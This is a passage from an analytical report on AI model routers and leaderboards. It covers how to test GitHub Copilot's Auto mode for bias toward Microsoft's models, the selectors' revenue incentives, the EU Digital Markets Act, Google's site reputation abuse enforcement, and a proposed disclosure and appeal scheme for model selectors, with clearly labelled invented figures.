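Taking the Microsoft models away and seeing whether customers do better or worse is a better test than counting how often Auto picks them, which can't settle the question. Fusion makes this practical because, according to GitHub (2026), administrators can disable a model for Fusion alone, so colleagues can still choose that model themselves.

The tester needs a few hundred tasks from the company's own work, with a program to check each result. The tester runs every task through the router twice, once with all the models available and once without Microsoft's. The two sets of runs should alternate through the day, because the router responds to how busy each model is. As a control, the tester repeats the tasks with a rival's model of similar price removed instead of Microsoft's, because removing any useful model should make a router slightly worse.

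The table shows an invented result for 400 tasks, each worth $1 to the customer if it succeeds.

| Models available | Tasks solved | Cost | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 312 | $40 | $272 |
| All except Microsoft's | 328 | $41 | $287 |
| All except a similar rival | 310 | $40 | $270 |

The customer gains $15 when Microsoft's models are removed and loses $2 when the rival's model is removed. The rival's model was therefore worth including, while Microsoft's models had been given work that other models would have done better.

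Luck could still explain the difference, so the tester should look at the tasks where the first two rows disagree. Suppose 36 tasks succeeded only without Microsoft's models and 20 succeeded only with them. If the models made no difference, the 56 tasks should split about evenly, with a standard error of 7.5 in the gap. The gap of 16 is 2.1 times that, and a gap at least that large would happen by chance in about one test in 30. This is enough to justify a second round of testing, but not a public accusation.

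Even a result that held up would not show why the router made these choices. HyDRA might overrate Microsoft's models because of a flaw in its training data. A router that is merely inaccurate should make mistakes in both directions, so the tester can count the mistakes in each. This requires running Microsoft's model and a rival's several times on every task to see which gives better value. Suppose the router wrongly picks Microsoft's model on 30 of the 100 tasks where the rival is better, and wrongly picks the rival on 10 of the 100 tasks where Microsoft's model is better.

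- Mistakes in Microsoft's favour: 30%
- Mistakes in the rival's favour: 10%

The gap of 20 points is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The router favors Microsoft, whether or not anybody intended it. Proof of intent would have to come from inside the company, as the evidence about exemptions did in the Google Shopping case.

Prices need separate attention because Microsoft sets the price of its own models. If Microsoft charges less than its rivals, a neutral router will pick its models more often, and customers gain from that. The tester should therefore compare the amounts customers are billed after any discount, not Microsoft's own running costs.

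The full test runs all eleven of Michelin's enabled models five times on each of 400 tasks. That is 22,000 runs, which cost $2,200 at 10 cents each. A large company can easily afford this. It could also disable any model whose removal improves its results, without determining whether Auto is biased. Users on the Free plan, where Auto is compulsory, can do neither, so they have to rely on larger customers or independent testers to publish their findings.

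### Who keeps the savings

A selector that owns no models can still have a stake in the choice, and how it earns money determines which model it gains from choosing. Suppose a task costs 10 cents on a large model and 2 cents on a small one. A tool that charges a flat 6 cents and pays for the model itself loses 4 cents on the large model and makes 4 cents on the small one. It therefore has an incentive to use the small model even when the large one is clearly better. Cursor is roughly in this position, since it keeps the savings from its fixed-price automatic mode.

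A marketplace that adds a 5.5% fee to the price, as OpenRouter reportedly does, earns 0.55 cents from the large model and 0.11 cents from the small one. It earns more when the expensive model is chosen, although the amounts are small and customers can leave if they find their bills too high. Arena's router has another conflict of interest, because some developers of the models it chooses among also pay Arena for evaluations.

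Copilot charges for each model at its standard rate, so a cheaper choice lowers the customer's bill. GitHub also gives a discount for leaving the choice to Copilot, initially 10% with Auto and, for a limited time, 30% with Fusion. The customer therefore shares in the savings, which is a clear advantage over a flat price. But GitHub may earn very different margins on two models that cost the customer the same. GitHub doesn't publish these margins, but suppose it keeps 10% of what customers pay for an outside model, and a Microsoft model costs 0.5 cents to run. On a 2-cent request, GitHub would earn 0.2 cents if it chose the outside model, while Microsoft would earn 1.5 cents if GitHub chose the Microsoft model.

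A flat price benefits customers because they know the bill in advance and the tool's maker carries the risk of expensive tasks. Customers who want that certainty could ask the maker to report how often each model was used, or to guarantee a success rate on an agreed set of tasks. A guarantee is better because the maker can still save money in ways that do no harm.

### Developers that route among their own models

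When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it described a system that sent most questions to an efficient model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. ChatGPT subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so OpenAI covers the cost of each answer, though the user still has to wait for it.

*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* analyses this arrangement as a game between a provider and a user. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each try, a user who keeps trying needs 1/*p* tries on average. If each try costs the provider *c* and takes time *t*, a solved task costs the provider *c*/*p* and takes the user *t*/*p* on average. When both models are worth waiting for, users stay whichever one the provider picks. The provider then spends least by picking the model with the lower *c*/*p*, but the user would prefer the one with the lower *t*/*p*.

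In this invented example, the two sides want different models.

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Success per try | 40% | 90% |
| Provider's cost per try | 1 cent | 4 cents |
| User's wait per try | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Provider's cost per solved task | 2.5 cents | 4.4 cents |
| User's wait per solved task | 50 seconds | 33 seconds |

The provider saves 1.9 cents per task by using the standard model, and the user waits 17 seconds longer.

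The paper also finds an incentive to slow the service down on purpose. Suppose the provider makes the standard model so slow that users give up after one failure. The provider then pays for one try instead of 2.5, but 60% of tasks end in failure. If *P* is the future income it loses each time a user abandons a task, slowing down pays when:

1 + 0.6*P* < 2.5

This holds when *P* is below 2.5 cents. A provider whose users can easily move to a rival will lose more than that, so competition protects users here. The paper assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that users know how the provider routes requests, which real users seldom do. It offers no evidence that any company slows its models for this reason.

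Letting users pick the reasoning model themselves removes much of the conflict for those who know when they need it. The provider could charge for the extra computing or limit how often each subscriber can use the model.

### What the Digital Markets Act covers

The EU's Digital Markets Act directly prohibits self-preferencing by gatekeepers, very large companies that the European Commission has designated for a particular service, such as a search engine, an app store or an operating system. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. The ban also covers crawling and indexing, and ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm to competition, as it had to in the Google Shopping case.

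The law's definition of ranking would suit AI routers well, because it applies whatever technology a company uses and even if the service presents only one result. But the definition covers only search engines, online intermediaries (such as marketplaces and app stores), social networks, video platforms and virtual assistants. It doesn't include cloud computing, so a router sold as a cloud service, such as the one in Microsoft's Foundry, would probably fall outside the rule even if the Commission designated Microsoft's cloud business.

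Copilot's Auto mode is not an obvious fit either. The Commission first designated Microsoft as a gatekeeper in September 2023, for Windows and LinkedIn, and designating one service doesn't extend the ranking rule to everything else the company sells. Copilot resembles a virtual assistant in some ways, since it takes written requests and can give access to other services. Microsoft could respond that customers buy one product from GitHub and that the models are components of it, an argument no court has settled.

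The rule therefore probably doesn't reach Copilot's Auto mode today. General competition law still applies, as it did to Google, but the Commission would have to show that Microsoft is dominant in some market and that its routing harms competition there. Neither law deals well with a developer that routes only among its own models, because it has no outside model to treat unfairly.

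## Google's penalties, appeals and published ranking rules

The Digital Markets Act has already changed how Google punishes spam in Europe, though it may not apply to Copilot. Publishers accused Google of applying a published rule unfairly, and the European Commission took up their complaint. Anyone who runs a model selector and penalises developers for gaming it can expect similar disputes.

### How Google enforces its spam rules

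Google's published spam policies include fairly specific examples. Its examples of link spam include paying for links and sending someone a product in exchange for an article that includes a link. An honest site owner can check a marketing plan against these examples before carrying it out. Google has also warned site owners against buying citations in its AI search features, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *June 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026).

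Software does most of the enforcement. Systems such as Penguin and Panda lower a site's rank without human review, so the owner gets no notice, has no decision to appeal, and can only improve the site and wait.

A manual action is a penalty that a member of Google's staff applies to a site. *Explaining manual actions* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the reviewer inspects the site, decides that it breaks a policy, and sets a flag that demotes the affected pages or removes them from search. Google notifies the owner through Search Console, its free service for people who run websites. The owner can then fix the problem and send a reconsideration request, which should say what was wrong and what has changed.

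Outsiders can prompt a manual action by reporting spam. In April 2026 Google said it would send the full text of these reports to the site's owner, which it says regulations require. The announcement caused a backlash. Google now refuses to process any report that contains personally identifying information, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New* (2026). The owner can answer the accusation, and the person who reported it has some protection, though a small shop reporting its only competitor would still be easy to identify.

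The amount of enforcement is hard to estimate. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, counts actions in Search separately for whole domains, hostnames, single addresses, images and incidents. These counts can't be meaningfully added together, because an action against one domain can affect thousands of pages. For manual actions alone, Google reported sending about 4.3 million messages worldwide in 2019. One owner can receive several messages, and the total doesn't show how many of the penalties were mistakes. The share of penalties that Google reversed on appeal would be more informative.

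### The site reputation abuse policy

Suppose a medical website lets another company publish a page about online casinos. The page ranks well because of the medical site's reputation, which has nothing to do with casinos. People in SEO call this parasite SEO, and Google banned it in March 2024 under the name "site reputation abuse".

At first the ban covered only pages that the host site published with little oversight, so publishers could avoid it by supervising their partners more closely. From November 2024, that oversight no longer exempted a page. Google explained in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that it had reviewed licensing deals, part-ownership and similar arrangements, and concluded that no amount of involvement by the host changed the nature of the content.

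Google defines third-party content broadly enough to include work by freelancers, so nearly every newspaper publishes some. Freelance articles and properly marked affiliate links, which earn the site a commission on sales, are allowed. A site breaks the rule only if it publishes third-party content to exploit its own ranking signals. A newspaper may run a partner's voucher page because its readers like vouchers, because Google will rank the page highly, or for both reasons, and the page would look the same in each case. Google says it doesn't simply accept the site's own account of its purpose.

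A site owner who receives a manual action can block the pages from Google's index, move them to a new domain or have in-house staff redo them. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Clarified Site Reputation Abuse Policy & Manual Actions*, moving the pages elsewhere on the same site may look like evasion and bring a wider penalty, links from the old site to the new one need the nofollow label, and an owner who blocks the pages must still write to Google to have the action lifted. These steps make sense if the aim is to stop the site's reputation passing to the pages, but a publisher that follows them loses most of the traffic that made the partnership worthwhile.

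Publishers said that Google was punishing them for ordinary business practices. Sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are normal sources of income for news organisations, and a manual action could remove such content from search almost overnight, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. According to The Current, the German media company ActMeraki complained in April 2025 that the spam policy was affecting revenue, and other European publishers' groups made similar complaints.

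### The European Commission's investigation

The Commission opened an investigation on November 13, 2025. Its monitoring indicated that Google was demoting publishers whose sites included content from commercial partners, according to Reuters' *Google hit with EU antitrust investigation into its spam policy* (2025). JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) reports that the Commission considered such content a legitimate way for publishers to earn money. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy*, the case rested on the ranking rule in Article 6(5) and on Article 6(12), which requires fair conditions of access for businesses that use the search engine.

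Google called the investigation misguided. In a statement reproduced in TechCrunch's *EU launches antitrust probe into how Google's anti-spam policy affects publishers*, it said a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy reasonable and consistently applied.

Google openly demotes pages that it believes break the policy, so the monitoring could not settle the argument over whether those pages deserved it. That would require independent reviewers to take a random sample of demoted pages and judge whether searchers were better off without them. Neither side appears to have published such a review.

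Google gave way before the Commission reached a decision. On August 28, 2026, it announced that from August 30 these manual actions would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says Google may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks independently.

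In *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, Rijo (2026) compares separation to withdrawing a subsidy. In a hypothetical example of how separation differs from a penalty, two newspapers each have a voucher section that gains 30 points from the newspaper's reputation, while a specialist voucher site scores 55 on its own merits.

| | Weak voucher section | Good voucher section |
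|---|---|---|
| Own merit | 40 | 60 |
| With the newspaper's reputation | 70, above the specialist | 90, above the specialist |
| After separation | 40, below the specialist | 60, above the specialist |
| After a manual action | Far down the results | Far down the results |

Ranking the two sections separately gives each the position it deserves, while a manual action also lowers the ranking of the good section. Like Google's decision to ignore bad links, separate ranking is fairer than a penalty but a weaker deterrent.

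ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from a US think tank that receives funding from technology companies, argues that the change could make European search results less useful and more open to spam. The worry is reasonable because Google says only that it "may" separate a section, and a weak section keeps its advantage until it does. ITIF wrote within days of the change and had no measurements of its effect. It also points out that Google was under pressure, as the Commission had fined the company €890 million under the DMA earlier that summer and a further breach could cost up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover.

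Google still applies the policy to the same pages and only shields searchers in the EEA from the effect. A Commission spokesman therefore overstated the change when he welcomed the "repeal" of the policy, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). The Commission said it would monitor the new arrangement, and it doesn't appear to have formally closed the case.

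Owners can still ask for reconsideration, and eligible sites can now take a dispute to mediation afterwards. But the milder remedy, in which a section of a site loses the benefit of its host's reputation, may be harder to contest. Google said in 2024 that this is not a demotion, so an owner whose traffic falls for that reason might get no notice and have no penalty to appeal.

Google was also slow to tell the site owners affected. It gave two days' warning on its blog and did not email them until November 4, more than two months after the change, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact*. Some of the emails went to sites that no longer had a manual action.

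Because of the split, a penalised page can now disappear from results in Boston and still rank in Berlin, so researchers can measure the effect of a manual action by running the same searches in both places. They would need unpenalised pages for comparison, because results differ between countries anyway.

### What secrecy protects

Google tells the public what its rules forbid but not exactly how it ranks pages, arguing that spammers would exploit the details. Critics reply that outsiders therefore can't check whether Google follows its own rules. Two sets of documents help show how much each kind of disclosure reveals.

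Google publishes well over 150 pages of guidelines for its search quality raters, the people it pays to judge search results. Raters assess how well a page meets the searcher's need and how good the page itself is, which depends most on whether it can be trusted. Their scores don't directly change any page's rank. Google uses the scores to decide whether a proposed change to its software improves the results.

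The guidelines describe the quality Google wants (*q* in the earlier equation) but give little detail about how its software measures it. Publishing them is much less risky than publishing the ranking formula, because the easiest way to impress a careful reader is often to write a better page. Some risk remains, since a spammer can fake what a rater looks for, for example by inventing a medical author with a photograph and a list of degrees.

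The internal documentation that leaked in May 2024 came closer to revealing Google's ranking formula. It listed more than 14,000 fields that Google's systems could store about pages, sites, links and clicks. One was named "siteAuthority", although Google staff had said for years that the company had no overall authority score for websites. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from information that might be outdated or lack context. "siteAuthority" might also measure something narrower than its name suggests.

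The leak contained no weights, so a spammer could not calculate how much any field affected rankings. Critics could still compare the list of fields with Google's public statements. On this evidence, naming the signals helps oversight more than it helps spammers, though a spammer who learns that clicks matter knows to fake them.

Weights are more useful to a developer trying to game the ranking. Suppose a router gives five tests weights of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and a developer can inflate its model's score on one of them by 10 points. If it knows the weights, it picks the first test and gains 5 points overall, compared with an average of 2 if it picks at random. Knowing the weights also helps an honest developer decide what to improve, which is why the dispute has no clear answer.

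Secrecy is also less effective against large developers, which can afford to send a router enough requests to estimate its weights. Hiding the weights may therefore mostly hold back small companies, which are the least able to game them.

### What EU law requires

Article 5 of Regulation 2019/1150, an EU law on how platforms treat business users, requires search engines to publish the main factors in their rankings and their relative importance. Marketplaces must do the same in their terms and conditions. Both must explain any way that payment can influence rank. If a search engine demotes or removes a site after a complaint from a third party, it must let the site's owner inspect the complaint. This regulation may be why Google decided to forward spam reports, though Google doesn't name a regulation in its notice.

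The law doesn't require companies to reveal their algorithms, or any information that would with reasonable certainty let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. This exemption is sensible, but it allows vague explanations. Google's public explanation of ranking mostly describes broad groups of factors such as relevance, quality and usability. It would not help a site owner work out why one section had lost half its traffic.

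Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendation systems and why some count for more than others. Users must be able to see and change any options the platform offers. Large services also undergo independent audits. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists Article 27(1) among the duties for which its auditors made recommendations, so even a company with Google's legal staff can have trouble meeting these duties.

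In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing most of Regulation 2019/1150, including Article 5, because newer laws overlap with it. Article 5 would lapse only if the European Parliament and the Council adopted the proposal.

Neither law fits AI selectors well:

- **Routers.** A router that returns one answer isn't a search engine for websites, and it doesn't publish other people's content as an online platform does. Regulation 2019/1150 also covers only marketplaces through which businesses reach consumers, while most customers of a router are businesses or programmers at work.
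- **Leaderboards.** A site such as Arena publishes its own ratings and doesn't arrange sales between developers and consumers, so it probably falls outside both laws.
- **Model marketplaces.** OpenRouter is the closest match, since it lists and ranks what other companies sell. But customers pay OpenRouter instead of the provider, and many of them aren't consumers.

Selectors will therefore mostly have to adopt such rules voluntarily, or because large customers insist on them.

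### What selectors publish now

| Selector | Signals | Individual choices | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's Auto router | Names the main ones | Shows customers, on request, the models considered and the reason for the choice | Dropped customer spending without explaining why |
| Arena | Publishes its ranking software and part of its votes | Reveals both models after each vote | Keeps a changelog and a list of removed models |
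| GitHub Copilot's Auto mode | Describes the main ones | Shows the chosen model but not why it rejected others | Announces new models and plan changes |

Each of the three does something better than the others, so most parts of a good scheme are already in use somewhere. Arena is the most open about how it calculates a ranking, and OpenRouter is the most open about why a customer got a particular model. The biggest gap is in what developers can expect when a selector suspects them of gaming. None of the three has an obvious counterpart to Google's reconsideration request.

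### A disclosure and enforcement scheme

The scheme below would suit a router or a leaderboard, although some items apply mainly to one or the other. It separates what a selector can safely publish immediately from what would help developers game the selection.

| Item | Publish at once | Delay or restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Every signal, and the quality it stands for | Weights, until new ones replace them; fraud checks, to an auditor only |
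| Payments | Models the selector's owner has a stake in, fees, discounts, and developers who are customers | Exact amounts, to an auditor only |
| Entry limits | The limit, and how many variants each developer tested | Scores of unreleased variants, for six months |
| Version identity | The exact version and settings tested, with a checksum for open-weight models | Dates and accounts used for retests, until afterwards |
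| Change log | What changed, when and why | Details of new fraud checks, to an auditor only |
| Decision records | To the customer: the model chosen, those rejected, and the reasons | To each developer: weekly totals for its own models |
| Penalties and appeals | The rules, the number of penalties and the share reversed | Evidence, in summary to the developer and in full to the reviewer |

Payments are the easiest item to publish, because knowing who pays whom doesn't help a developer inflate a score. Version identity is nearly as safe to publish, but the timing of retests should be kept secret, since a provider that knew the date could serve the right model just for that day.

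Publishing old weights lets outsiders check past rankings without showing developers what to aim for next. This works only if the weights have changed by the time they are published. If a router used the same weights for two years, its operator would have to either publish them while they were still in use or never publish them. Giving them to an independent auditor each year would be better.

Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of three private entries at a time, which is a reasonable start. If three identical entries received 1,000 votes each, luck would raise the best score by only about 9 points. But a developer could enter three more the following week, so the selector should also publish the running total of each developer's private entries.

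Customers should get decision records, even though developers can collect them too, for the same reason that OpenRouter is right to name the model in each response. Weekly totals are safer to give to developers. For example, a developer could learn that the router considered its model for 40,000 debugging requests and rejected it for 30,000 of them because of price. The developer would then know what to improve, but not how the router decided each request.

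Penalties should start with the mildest measure that corrects the ranking. If a model has suspicious votes or purchases, the selector can ignore them. If the provider serves a different version from the one tested, the selector can withdraw the score until somebody retests the service. Suspension should require evidence that the developer or provider itself set out to deceive, such as special treatment of the tester's account.

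Every penalty needs a notice, but a detailed notice can teach a developer who is gaming the selector how to avoid detection. Suppose a developer runs 40 fake accounts and the selector catches 25. If the notice lists those 25, the developer can work out what the other 15 did differently and create more accounts like them. The notice should state the rule, the period, the kind of evidence and the effect on the score. A reviewer who had no part in the original decision would see the full list.

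A careful review costs far less than a wrongful suspension. If a router brings a developer $50,000 in sales a week, a four-week suspension costs the developer $200,000 in sales. Two days of a reviewer's time might cost $2,000, so a review is worth its cost even if only one appeal in a hundred succeeds. But the selector pays for the review while the developer bears the loss, so the selector has a reason to skimp. Developers could pay a deposit, refunded if they win and waived for small companies. The selector should also have to decide within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, because a developer that wins its appeal after three months may already have lost its customers.
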